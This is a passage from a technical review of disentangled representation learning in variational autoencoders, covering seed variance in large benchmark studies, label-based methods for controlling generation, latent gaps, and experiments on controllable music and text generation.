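Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* to find out how reliably these methods work. They compared β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths (for β-VAE, values of β from 1 to 16), using 50 random seeds per setting on each of seven datasets. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the other random choices in training.

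The datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, pictures of cars and of toys, and three harder versions of dSprites with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or backgrounds cut from Munch's painting *The Scream*. All models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latent dimensions. Each model was scored with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG, modularity, DCI disentanglement and SAP.

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently best. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. A model trained with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than one trained with a good setting and an unlucky seed. This is awkward for users, because they have no basis for choosing one seed over another.

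The study also found that the total correlation of sampled codes generally fell as the penalty grew. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, however, the total correlation of the encoder's means rose substantially. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because its penalty applies to the means directly. Encoder noise may explain the difference between means and sampled codes. Suppose the means on two axes each have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The means then have a total correlation of 0.83 nats, while the sampled codes have a correlation of only 0.09 and a total correlation of 0.004 nats.

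Random sampling draws each coordinate independently, so it helps if the sampled codes seen in training were independent too. Editing usually starts from a picture's mean code. If the means on the size and colour axes are correlated, changing only one of them produces a pair of values that real pictures seldom have, even if the sampled codes were independent.

The 37% should be treated with some caution. The study fixed the architecture, the optimiser and the number of axes, and tried only six penalty strengths per method, chosen in advance. It trained β-TCVAE on batches of 64 pictures, whereas the original work used 2,048, and some methods might have done better with other settings. The results also do not contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose β-TCVAE had the better median at a β tuned for it. The advantage of one objective over another may be real but small compared with the differences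 between runs. The datasets also favoured disentanglement because they had few factors, all independent and evenly distributed, so there is little reason to expect the methods to be more reliable on ordinary photographs.

Locatello and colleagues later extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and added an eighth dataset, MPI3D, which consists of real photographs of a robot arm. The shares of variance were the same. They also looked at sample reconstructions, which were blurry but recognisable on most of the datasets outside the dSprites family. Against the *Scream* backgrounds, the models failed to reproduce the object's shape at all, so users could not have chosen between a square and a heart, whatever the models' scores.

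### Choosing a model without labels

If seeds matter this much, a user could train many models and keep the best, but would need a way to identify it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tested several methods that need no labels for the target dataset.

No general rule for choosing the penalty strength worked, because the best strength varied with the method, dataset and disentanglement score. Quantities available from training, such as the reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the ELBO and the total correlation, had no consistent relation to these scores.

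A user might also find good settings on a labelled dataset such as dSprites and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, Locatello and colleagues chose the best method and strength by one score on one dataset, then compared a model with those settings, trained from another seed, with a randomly chosen model. The transferred settings did at least as well as the random choice in the following shares of trials:

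| Settings chosen using | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| The same score on the same dataset | 80.7% |
| A different score on the same dataset | 62.6% |
| The same score on a different dataset | 59.3% |
| A different score on a different dataset | 54.9% |

Guessing would succeed about 50% of the time, or slightly more because ties count as successes. Labels therefore help a good deal if they come from the target dataset but very little if they come from another, except between dSprites and its coloured version. Even with good settings, the seed is still chosen at random.

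These results apply to users who have no information about concepts. Someone who wants to control size can decode traversals from a few dozen starting pictures for each model and look for an axis that changes size. This is a form of supervision, because the person supplies the concept, but it may take only minutes per model. It is a practical way around the selection problem when the concept is easy to see and the user needs only one or two axes to work.

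### Unsupervised training in 2026

Recent work has weakened the case that disentanglement needs a specialised VAE objective. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) trained ordinary autoencoders, with no prior and no noise in the code, and then applied linear ICA to the codes. It varied only one setting, weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights.

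The argument is that if the decoder roughly preserves distances, so that equal steps in the code make roughly equal changes in the picture, then training determines the code up to a rotation and a small distortion. ICA can then find the right rotation, provided the true factors are independent and not normally distributed. Weight decay helps the decoder preserve distances, and benchmark datasets with evenly spread factors meet ICA's conditions.

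They measured modularity, compactness and explicitness (how well the code as a whole captures the factors), each on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over four datasets, the scores were:

| Model | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Autoencoder alone | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |

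On average, the simple recipe roughly matches the specialised models, with slightly better modularity and clearly worse compactness, but the results differ widely between datasets. On 3D Shapes, ICA raised the autoencoder's modularity from 0.34 to 0.79. On MPI3D's photographs, the increase was only from 0.42 to 0.44, below β-TCVAE's 0.51. Nelson and colleagues took the scores for β-VAE and β-TCVAE from earlier work and, as that work had, used labels to select the models they reported. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve at its best, but not how often a run chosen without labels would reach that level.

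Lower compactness makes sampling harder, since a user has to find and set every axis that affects size. A plain autoencoder also has no prior to sample from, so a user would first have to fit a distribution to its codes. Editing is easier, because the ICA step is linear and the user can reverse it before decoding. For editing, the recipe may be a reasonable alternative to a β-VAE, and it needs less tuning.

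Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, report that objectives that work on images may be ineffective on tabular data. Neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so a strong penalty can compress an image's code without losing much information. The columns of a table overlap less, so the same penalty may discard information that the rest of the code cannot replace. Their objective combines AnnealedVAE's target C with FactorVAE's penalty on dependence, and they suggest a larger C for tables.

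Lang and colleagues also caution against trusting any single run, because results vary between runs. Different random starting weights can lead to different codes, and even when two runs find the same factors, size may be on the third axis in one and the seventh in the other. They therefore recommend training several models, matching their axes and combining the results. This gives a more dependable account of what VAEs tend to learn from a dataset, though a user still has to generate from one particular model.

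To interpret an axis, they measure its traversals instead of inspecting them by eye. They traverse every axis from each record's code, compute how much each output column varies, and average the results over all records. The resulting table shows how strongly each column responds to each axis. This method needs no known factors, and because it covers many starting points, it does not rely on a single selected row of pictures. However, it does not check whether columns change in a consistent direction. A column that rises along the axis for half the records and falls for the other half gets the same value as one that always rises.

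Of these studies of unsupervised training, only the one by Lang and colleagues measures how the decoder's output responds to a single axis. The others score codes and present generated output as traversal pictures, sample reconstructions or an overall reconstruction error. The 12,000-model experiment computed every disentanglement score from the encoder's means, so its findings about seeds and methods apply to codes. Nobody measured how many of its decoders would consistently draw large shapes when a user fixed the size axis at a large value.

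## Sampling with one concept fixed

A user can generate a hundred large shapes by fixing the size axis and sampling the others, but only if they know which axis encodes size and which value on it produces large shapes. Unsupervised training provides the axes and the decoder, but someone who can tell a large shape from a small one must still find the size axis, choose the value and check the results.

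### Finding and calibrating the axis

With the usual prior, swapping two latent axes or reversing one doesn't change the training objective, so nothing in a trained model marks an axis as "size" or one end of it as "large". Labelled examples can supply this information. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, trained a VAE with 80 latent axes on restaurant reviews without sentiment labels. They then used labelled reviews to test how well each axis, on its own, predicted whether a review was positive. One axis had an accuracy of about 75%, and the others about 50%, which is chance.

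Twenty labelled reviews would probably not have been enough to identify that axis. Suppose a user splits each axis at zero and keeps any axis that sorts at least 15 of the 20 reviews correctly, in either direction. An irrelevant axis would pass by chance about 4% of the time, so about three of the 79 irrelevant axes would be kept. With 200 labelled reviews, an irrelevant axis would almost never sort 75% of them correctly.

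Once the user has found the axis for size, they can calibrate it roughly with percentiles. If size rises steadily along the axis and the training codes on it follow the standard normal prior, a value of 1.5 should give a shape larger than 93% of those in the training data, or smaller than 93% of them if size falls steadily instead. One labelled pair of pictures is enough to show the direction, but converting percentiles into actual sizes requires measurements of the training shapes.

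Calibrating the decoder directly is safer, since these assumptions may fail. The user sets the axis to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn, draws 100 sets of the other coordinates for each setting, and measures the size of all 500 decoded shapes. The average size at each setting gives a calibration curve, and the spread around it measures how inconsistently the axis controls size. In the model with axes rotated by 45 degrees, a user could raise the average size to 2 by increasing the setting from 2 to 2.83, but the spread would stay the same.

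The final check needs a criterion for success. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, propose a two-part test for edits. The output must have the requested value with at least a chosen probability, and every other attribute must stay within a chosen distance of its original value. A picture generated from scratch has no original, so the user has to check instead that the other concepts appear in the right proportions across the whole batch. The user should also count outputs that make no sense, as Pati and Lerch did when they measured the share of valid melodies.

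### Conditioning and intervening

The right proportions depend on what the user means by fixing size. Suppose that half the training shapes are large, half are blue, and 90% of the large ones are blue:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 45% | 5% |
| Small | 5% | 45% |

If 90% of the large shapes in the data are blue, but only 50% of all shapes are, then conditioning on "large" and intervening on size should give different batches. Conditioning means generating shapes distributed like the large ones in the data, so 90% of the batch should be blue. Intervening means setting the size to "large" and letting colour vary as it does in the data as a whole, so 50% should be blue. If size and colour have separate latent axes, fixing the size axis and drawing the colour axis independently gives the same result as intervening.

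Conditioning suits a user who wants realistic examples of large shapes. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) illustrates independent control with body height and foot length. The two are correlated, but people can easily imagine one changing without the other, and a model that separates them may work better on a population where the correlation is different. Independent control also matters for fairness when one of the correlated factors is a protected attribute such as sex.

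A causal intervention is slightly different, because changing one factor in the world also changes whatever it causes. If being large made a shape turn blue, enlarging shapes would still give 90% blue ones, but if a third factor influenced both size and colour, enlarging them would leave the share at 50%. Both explanations fit the same table of frequencies, so training a VAE on pictures alone can't establish which is true. Independent draws give 50% blue shapes in either case.

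A user with separate axes can produce either batch. For the conditional batch, the user draws blue values on the colour axis for 90 of the 100 codes and red values for the other ten. Turning conditional samples into an even mix is more wasteful, because the user would have to discard eight of every nine blue shapes, leaving 20 of the 100 pictures, ten of each colour.

### Training on correlated concepts

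Separate axes are hard to learn from such data. If size and colour each have an axis and the axes are independent under the prior, only 25% of generated shapes will be both large and blue, compared with 45% in the data. A model with an independent prior and a separate axis for each concept therefore can't match correlated data exactly. A model can match the data by making the axes dependent in its prior or by mixing the concepts on its axes, but if the prior is fixed and independent, it can only do so by mixing.

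In this example, keeping the concepts separate lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.37 nats per picture, which is the mutual information between size and colour. That loss is small compared with the total KL penalties of around 20 nats in Hoffman and Johnson's larger models, but it still favours mixing the concepts. Träuble and colleagues proved a general result for correlated factors that a smooth invertible function can turn into the prior's independent variables: a model can reach the best possible likelihood only if its axes mix the factors. The disentangled code is therefore not among the best solutions, whereas under the earlier impossibility theorem, which assumes independent factors, it is one of infinitely many equally good ones.

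Normal distributions show what a mixed model does when a user fixes an axis. Let size s and colour c have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, with higher values of c for bluer shapes. These axes are independent standard normals, as the prior requires:

z₁ = (s + c)/1.90  and  z₂ = (c − s)/0.63

The decoder reverses them, so s = 0.95z₁ − 0.32z₂ and c = 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂. A user who calibrates z₁ will find that it predicts size well, since fixing it removes 90% of the variance in size. With z₁ fixed at 2, the average size is 1.90. The colours in the batch, however, match neither of the two things the user might have wanted:

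| Method | Average colour | Standard deviation of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing z₁ at 2 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
| Conditioning on a size of 1.90 | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| Intervening to set size to 1.90 | 0 | 1 |

The batch is bluer and more uniform than real shapes of that size. A check on size alone would miss this.

Träuble and colleagues found the same arrangement of axes in trained models. They made versions of 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D in which pairs of factors were correlated, and trained 2,880 models on them with the six unsupervised methods that Locatello and colleagues had compared. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in 3D Shapes, models typically used two axes for the pair, one along the line where size and angle rise together and the other across it.

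They measured the mixing by scoring how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the codes. At the strongest correlation, the correlated pair in 3D Shapes scored 0.38, against a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. This fell to 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect at the strongest correlation was much smaller on the other datasets, with 0.17 against 0.13 on dSprites and 0.20 against 0.16 on MPI3D. Scores averaged over all factors can hide the problem. Of the 180 models trained on the most strongly correlated version of 3D Shapes, even the one with the best DCI score mixed size with viewing angle.

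A few labels can correct much of the entanglement in the codes. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled pictures to fit a linear regression from the two mixed axes to the two factors, which reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, the score fell only to 0.15. Linear regression failed when the correlation was spread over more than two axes, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order, though a nonlinear network could help in those cases.

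To sample, a user would invert the regression, choosing a size and an angle and solving for the two latent values. In the example with normal distributions, a shape of size 2 and average colour requires z₁ = 1.05 and z₂ = −3.16. Only about one prior draw in 600 has a z₂ that far from zero. The labels make it possible to find the right code, but they don't train the decoder on codes near it. Some of the decoders in the study did still reconstruct combinations absent from training.

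Weak supervision during training worked better. Träuble and colleagues used the method of Locatello, Poole and colleagues to train 360 models on pairs of pictures that differed in one factor. They chose the pairs so that both pictures followed the correlation. The models often reached a perfect DCI score, however strong the correlation was. Such a model has the aligned axes a user needs to intervene. But with an independent prior, its random samples can't have the same mix of factor combinations as the data.

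### Codes the decoder never learned

The prior penalty is meant to spread the codes that the decoder trains on over the whole prior, but it does this weakly. It measures the divergence of the codes from the prior, KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which becomes large when codes lie where the prior is thin but can stay small when part of the prior is empty. If the codes evenly fill only half of the prior's probability, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and half of all random draws from the prior land in a latent gap. Training will still favor this arrangement if it improves reconstruction by more than 0.69 nats per picture.

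Correlated concepts produce gaps of this kind when the axes are aligned. In the table of large and blue shapes, 10% of the training pictures are large and red or small and blue, but 50% of independent draws produce one of those combinations. If large shapes were always blue and small ones always red, half the draws would fall in regions where the decoder had never received a code. The gaps also multiply as more concepts are correlated. With three separate pairs of concepts, each perfectly correlated in this way, only one draw in eight would avoid all the gaps.

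Fixing an axis at an extreme value makes the problem worse. Among 10,000 pictures whose codes follow the prior, only about 13 would lie above 3 on the size axis, too few to cover every combination of colour, shape and position that the other axes will produce.

Xu and colleagues tested how much gaps matter using the sentiment axis they had found in their text model. They encoded a review, moved its code along that axis towards the opposite sentiment, and decoded the result. A separate classifier judged whether the new sentence had the requested sentiment. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping sequences of words, to measure how much of the original wording survived.

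| Change to the code | Requested sentiment | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Axis moved by one standard deviation | 27% | 27.9 |
| Axis moved by two standard deviations | 57% | 11.7 |
| Axis moved to its extreme in the training data | 88% | 4.6 |
| Xu and colleagues' own model | 60% | 33.7 |

A large enough move nearly always changed the sentiment, but the new sentence had little to do with the old one. In one example, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and food in Charlotte. The moved codes were also less probable under the aggregate posterior, and larger moves made them even less probable. Xu and colleagues mapped how the training codes connect to one another and found one connected region in a model of images but many separate regions in the text model. A straight move out of one region is likely to pass through a gap or end in one.

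The content could also have been lost because the sentiment axis held some of the subject matter, in which case moving along it would change the subject even without gaps. Xu and colleagues' own model provides better evidence for their explanation. It confines part of the code to a triangle whose corners stand for different kinds of content, and adds a training term that spreads the reviews over the whole triangle. Without that term, most of the triangle was empty. Adding it raised the share of outputs with the requested sentiment from 12% to 60%. This model also trained without labels, but Xu and colleagues needed ten positive and ten negative sentences to find out which corner was which.

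*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (2021) challenges part of this account. It reports that gaps are densely distributed throughout the latent space, but disputes that they hold no useful information. It also notes that earlier work looked for gaps using only the encoder. That would fit Kalinin's observation that a code from a sparse region can still decode well.

### Learning a distribution of latents for each label

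A designer who has labels before training can avoid the search for an axis by giving the label to the model. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, introduced the conditional VAE. For a picture x with label y, its objective is a lower bound on the probability of the picture given the label:

log p(x | y) ≥ E[log p(x | z, y)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | y))

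The encoder and decoder both receive the label y. To generate a large shape, the user sets y to "large", draws z from p(z | y), and decodes z and y together. The prior for z can depend on the label or be the same for all labels.

In Sohn and colleagues' experiments, the condition was usually an image. In one, the model received a quarter of a handwritten digit and generated the rest. Different draws of z completed the same quarter in different ways, sometimes as different digits, while an ordinary network produced a single blurry answer. During training, z came from an encoder that received the complete picture, but during generation it came from a prior that received only the condition. Raising the weight of the KL term didn't fix this mismatch, so Sohn and colleagues also trained the decoder on values of z drawn from the prior.

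A conditional VAE with size as its only label learns to condition on size. If it matches the data in the example, 90% of its large shapes are blue. Suppose z has the same prior for both labels. Then 10% of draws of z give blue shapes with the label "small", and 90% do with "large". Editing a shape by switching its label while keeping z must therefore change the colour for at least 80% of draws. If the designer supplies colour as a second label, the user can choose the colour separately, and so can either condition or intervene on size.

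A yes-or-no label also contains little information about what a concept looks like. Klys, Snell and Zemel (2018), in *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders*, give each label two latent axes of its own. In the plane for the glasses label, the codes for faces without glasses cluster tightly around one point, and the codes for faces with glasses form a wider cluster elsewhere. A user can choose a style of glasses by picking a point in the wider cluster. To keep information about glasses out of the remaining latents, a second network learns to predict the label from them, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

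Klys and colleagues changed attributes in face images and used a classifier to check whether the new attribute appeared. For the ordinary VAE in their comparison, they made each change by adding the difference between the average codes of two groups.

| Model | Facial expression | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 19.1% | 25.0% | 49.8% |
| Conditional VAE | 63.0% | 96.0% | 88.9% |
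| Conditional subspace model | 76.2% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

They acknowledge that this test doesn't penalise poor images, and that pushing an attribute to an extreme can raise the accuracy while making the picture worse. A second test compared each edited face with real photographs of the same person showing the requested expression. The squared error was 71.1 for the subspace model, 74.3 for the conditional VAE and 91.2 for the unedited face. The subspace model's advantage is smaller here, but the test is better because it also penalises changes to the person's identity.

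Removing label information from the remaining latents causes a problem when concepts are correlated. If colour predicts size 90% of the time, latents that contain no information about size can't encode colour either. At least some of the colour information then has to move to the size axes, so changing size may also change colour.

Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, also argue against using the label itself as a latent variable. A "smiling" label can't make a face smile slightly more, and it doesn't describe the many ways of smiling. Labels also tend to depend on one another, so a prior that draws them independently will not match the data. In their model, each label has its own continuous latents, and a classifier has to predict the label from those latents alone. The model also learns p(z_c | y), the distribution of these latents for each label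 value. To generate smiling faces, a user samples from the distribution for "smiling", without separate calibration. The user still chooses the labels, and can sample them independently or in the combinations that occur in the data.

To test the model, Joy and colleagues combined the label latents of one face with the remaining latents of another. This resembles a consistency test, but the remaining latents come from real pictures instead of the prior. A separate classifier's log-probabilities for the labels should stay the same after the swap. They changed by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.14 for a model that used labels directly as latents. When only 0.4% of the training pictures had labels, the changes were 1.18 and 2.12. The concepts were still not fully separated. For example, the latent for "necktie" also encoded whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck.

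### Galaxies and sentences

These methods suit scientific simulations because the labels are exact. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) trained a VAE on simulated telescope images of galaxies. Each image came with five known quantities: the galaxy's brightness and radius, two measures of distortion by gravity, and the amount of blur. For each quantity the designer chooses to supply, one latent has a narrow normal prior centred on the known value for that image. The remaining latents have a standard normal prior and encode everything else about the image.

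This calibrates the axes during training. Ganguli and colleagues rescaled every quantity to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 on the radius axis should mean a radius halfway through its range. The user should draw values for the other labelled axes from the ranges in the data, because standard normal draws would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 about two thirds of the time, and the decoder has hardly trained on such values.

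There is less evidence for control than for disentanglement. Ganguli and colleagues scored the codes by how much of each quantity's total correlation with the latents belonged to a single axis. With all five quantities supplied, their model scored 0.88 and a β-VAE 0.48. They also showed traversals in which radius and distortion changed as intended. In another test, they added noise to one group of latents for 1,000 images and measured how much the decoded images changed. When all five quantities were supplied, noise in the remaining latents had no visible effect, which suggests that the labelled axes held nearly all the information. When only brightness and blur were supplied, the same noise changed the images a great deal. None of these tests shows whether a galaxy decoded at 0.7 on the radius axis has the radius the user asked for. Measuring the radius in the decoded images would test this.

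Sentences are harder to control, because a concept may occupy a region of latent space rather than an axis. In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) trained a VAE on short scientific explanations, with a prior that depends on each sentence's sequence of semantic roles, such as who acts and what is acted on. To change the verb "cause" to "mean", Zhang labelled latent codes by their verb and trained a decision tree to separate the two groups. The tree's thresholds on individual axes show which coordinates to move and how far.

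The tree distinguished the two verbs with 87% accuracy. When Zhang followed its path from 100 sentences with "cause", 71% ended with "mean". This figure counts only the verb, and the rest of the sentence often changed too. One path went from a sentence about fire causing chemical change, through one about smoke harming organisms, to one about what fire means. Straight lines between sentences with different structures could also pass through nonsense about unrelated numbers, which Zhang attributes to gaps between clusters of codes.

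## Experiments that measure disentanglement and control in the same model

To test whether disentanglement scores predict control, researchers have to score a model's codes, then change those codes and measure what the decoder produces. Pati and Lerch did both in their 2021 study of VAEs that generate short melodies. Melodies suit this test because a simple program can determine a melody's scale or rhythm from its notes, so researchers don't have to train a second network to judge the output.

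### Melodies with nine known factors

The melodies come from a dataset that Pati, Gururani and Lerch (2020) introduced in *dMelodies* and loosely modelled on dSprites. Each melody lasts two bars and has twelve notes, three for each of four chords. Nine factors determine it completely:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Tonic (the note on which the scale starts) | 12 |
| Octave | 3 |
| Scale (major, harmonic minor or blues) | 3 |
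| Rhythm of the first bar | 28 |
| Rhythm of the second bar | 28 |
| Direction of the notes in each of the four chords (up or down) | 2 for each chord |

The factors are independent, and each of the 1,354,752 combinations occurs once.

Pati and colleagues first trained β-VAE, AnnealedVAE and FactorVAE on these melodies without labels. The disentanglement scores were at most slightly below those on dSprites, but the models reconstructed their input much less accurately. A model that reconstructs melodies poorly is of little use for editing them, even if its disentanglement scores are high. AnnealedVAE and FactorVAE struggled to reach a median reconstruction accuracy of 40%. β-VAE exceeded 90% at some settings, but raising β to improve MIG severely reduced its accuracy. On dSprites, a larger β improved MIG without such a loss.

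### Three ways to tie an axis to a label

In their 2021 study, Pati and Lerch used labels for the whole training set. They assigned each factor its own latent axis and added a loss that ties that axis to the factor's label. They compared three such losses.

I-VAE attaches a linear classifier to each assigned axis and trains it to predict the factor's category from that axis alone. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the categories, so "up" may lie at either end of a chord's axis.

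S2-VAE uses a loss that Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) developed for images in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They trained more than 52,000 models and found that adding as few as 100 labelled images to training gave better disentanglement scores than using the labels to choose among unsupervised models. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which matches an axis to a target between 0 and 1. Pati and Lerch numbered the categories of each factor and spaced them evenly over that range, so the targets for the three scales were 0, ½ and 1. If a logistic function converts the axis to the same range, as is usual with this loss, the harmonic minor scale, whose target is ½, belongs at 0 on the axis. All but the first and last of the 28 rhythms belong between −3.26 and 3.26, a range that contains nearly all draws from a standard normal prior. The loss therefore fixes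 the positions of the categories as well as their order.

AR-VAE comes from an earlier paper, *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders* by Pati and Lerch (2020). Its loss looks only at order. For every pair of examples in a training batch, it computes

|tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ)|

and averages the results. Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two examples' values on the assigned axis, aᵢ and aⱼ are their attribute values, and δ is a constant. The sign function gives 1 if the first attribute value is larger, −1 if it is smaller and 0 if the two are equal. With δ = 1, a pair in the right order and one unit apart on the axis contributes 1 − 0.76 = 0.24, and the same pair in the wrong order contributes 1.76. Adding 5 to every code on the axis would leave the loss unchanged, so only the prior penalty keeps the codes near zero.

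### Similar scores, different control

Pati and Lerch trained each of the three label-based methods at three strengths of the label loss, with three random seeds per setting, and compared the results with an unsupervised β-VAE. All three methods beat the β-VAE on MIG, modularity and SAP, by a wide margin on MIG and SAP. They differed little from one another, and all reconstructed melodies with more than 90% accuracy.

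To measure control, Pati and Lerch encoded a real melody and moved one assigned axis to six evenly spaced values, between the lowest and highest that occurred in validation data. They decoded the six codes and counted how many of the resulting melodies differed from the original in each attribute:

A(m, n) = Σᵢ [aₙ(zᵢᵐ) ≠ aₙ(z)]

Here z is the original code, zᵢᵐ is the code after the i-th move along the axis for attribute m, and aₙ is the value of attribute n in the decoded melody. The bracket is 1 if the attribute has changed and 0 if it hasn't. They averaged the counts over 1,024 test melodies and three seeds, then divided each row by its largest entry to get the attribute-change matrix. If each axis changed only its own attribute, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the β-VAE, which has no assigned axes, they used the axis that shared the most information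 with each attribute.

The β-VAE did worst, because moving one of its axes usually changed several attributes at once. I-VAE and S2-VAE had clearly smaller side effects than AR-VAE, although this difference did not show up in the disentanglement scores. With all three label-based methods, scale was the attribute that most often changed by accident.

Pati and Lerch also decoded 10,000 codes sampled from the latent space and checked whether each attribute had a value that exists in the dataset. A chord whose notes go neither up nor down has no valid direction, for example, and a melody with stray notes may fit none of the three scales. They call the share of valid values, averaged over attributes, the latent density ratio:

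| Method | Share of valid attribute values |
|---|---|
| S2-VAE | 0.544 |
| I-VAE | 0.448 |
| AR-VAE | 0.244 |

These figures are averages over attributes, so the share of melodies valid in every respect can be no higher and is probably much lower. The same decoders reconstructed real melodies with more than 90% accuracy, so they worked well on codes from the encoder but badly on much of the rest of the latent space.

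### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix records whether an attribute changed, but not what it changed to. If a user asks for a blues scale and gets a harmonic minor one, or notes that fit no scale, the formula still counts a change of scale. This matters for I-VAE because, in a plot of its decoder's output over two latent axes, Pati and Lerch found only five of the 28 rhythms, in a different order from the encoder's. A model that could produce only five rhythms would give users no way to get the other 23, but it would still do very well on the diagonal. Most starting melodies have one of those 23 rhythms, so every move from them would count as a change.

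Dividing each row by its largest entry also hides the absolute size of an axis's effect and makes the rows hard to compare. A perfect axis for a chord's direction would change the direction in about three of six moves, since there are only two directions. A perfect rhythm axis would change the rhythm in nearly all six. If moving either axis also altered the scale in 1.5 of the six melodies on average, that side effect would appear as 0.5 in the chord direction row and about 0.25 in the rhythm row.

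The test is also limited to editing. It starts from real melodies and moves one axis, so it measures something close to restrictiveness. The latent density ratio covers sampled codes, but measures only whether their attributes are valid. Neither measures how many melodies would have a requested rhythm if a user fixed the rhythm axis and sampled the rest. The plots over two axes offer some evidence. With S2-VAE, the rhythm changed gradually along its own axis, but the scale also changed along an axis that was not assigned to any factor. Each plot shows one slice of the latent space, so it can reveal a failure of consistency but can't measure how common the failure is.

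A tester could fill most of these gaps by calibrating the decoder on each axis, as a user would before sampling. For each of the 28 rhythms, the tester could count how often the decoded melody has the requested rhythm.

### Why the decoders differed

Pati and Lerch's explanation is that the labels trained strong encoders but left the decoders weak. The losses support this, because each one compares a label with the encoder's value on an axis, and none measures the attributes of a generated melody. The decoder learns only from reconstruction, so it can infer the scale from any coordinates that encode it, including those the designer assigned to other attributes.

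AR-VAE is the clearest case of disentanglement without control. Its encoder separated the three scales along the assigned axis, but moving along that axis in the plotted slice didn't change the scale of the decoded melody. Either the decoder depended on other coordinates for the scale, or the slice ran through a region where the decoder no longer responded properly. The encoder's codes for scale also weren't centred on zero, which the loss permits because it depends only on differences between codes.

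Latent gaps are the second part of the explanation. Consistent with this, S2-VAE and I-VAE had more valid output and fewer side effects than AR-VAE. But the three methods differ in several ways, so this comparison can't establish that gaps caused the side effects. A stronger test would fill the gaps while keeping the label loss the same, much as Xu and colleagues did when they spread their text codes over a whole triangle.

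Some attributes are also harder to control than others. Pati and Lerch suggest that the scale was hard to control because it is the most complex attribute. It depends on pitches throughout the melody, whereas a chord's direction depends on only three notes. One wrong note can leave a melody in none of the three scales. If each of the twelve notes were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all twelve would be right only 54% of the time.

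The study is good evidence that a high score on MIG, modularity or SAP isn't sufficient for control. It doesn't count against disentanglement as Shu and colleagues define it for the generator, because the AR-VAE didn't meet that definition.

### The claim that disentanglement is necessary

Pati and Lerch found that disentangled representations are not sufficient for control, but their design could not show that such representations are necessary. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) nevertheless cite Pati and Lerch for the view that disentangled representations are "necessary but not sufficient" for control.

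Testing whether control requires disentanglement means looking for models that give control without being disentangled. The only model in the study with low disentanglement scores, the β-VAE, also gave the worst control. But the attribute-change matrix measures the effect of moving one axis at a time, so it would miss any control that comes from moving two axes together. The β-VAE was also trained without labels, so its poor control may have had causes other than its low scores. Pati and Lerch mention that methods that give the attribute to the decoder as an extra input often perform better. These methods need no axis for the attribute.

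For the 2026 paper's own experiments, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues audited three music models of a different kind, which work on recorded sound. Each model splits a recording into two codes, one meant to hold the timbre (the characteristic sound of an instrument) and the other the structure, such as pitch and rhythm. A user could then combine the timbre of one recording with the structure of another. Each code consists of many numbers, so the models aim to separate two groups of concepts, not to give each concept its own axis.

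The audit retrained all three systems on 145 hours of synthetic music and tested how well simple classifiers could read musical properties from the codes. To measure leakage, it compared a classifier that received only the intended code with one that received both. If adding the timbre code makes it easier to identify a note, the timbre code must contain information about pitch. The differences were:

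| System | Instrument (accuracy) | Root note (accuracy) | Chord type (accuracy) | Tempo (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-VQ-VAE | 0.002 | 0.318 | 0.311 | 0.478 |
| TS-DSAE | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.174 |
| AFTER | 0.068 | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.382 |

The structure code of SS-VQ-VAE identified the root note with an accuracy of 0.40, and adding the timbre code raised this to about 0.72, so the timbre code held a good deal of pitch information that belonged in the structure code. In AFTER, some timbre information leaked into the structure code, and more leaked (0.151) when the researchers removed a training objective meant to separate the two. In all three systems, the timbre code carried information about tempo.

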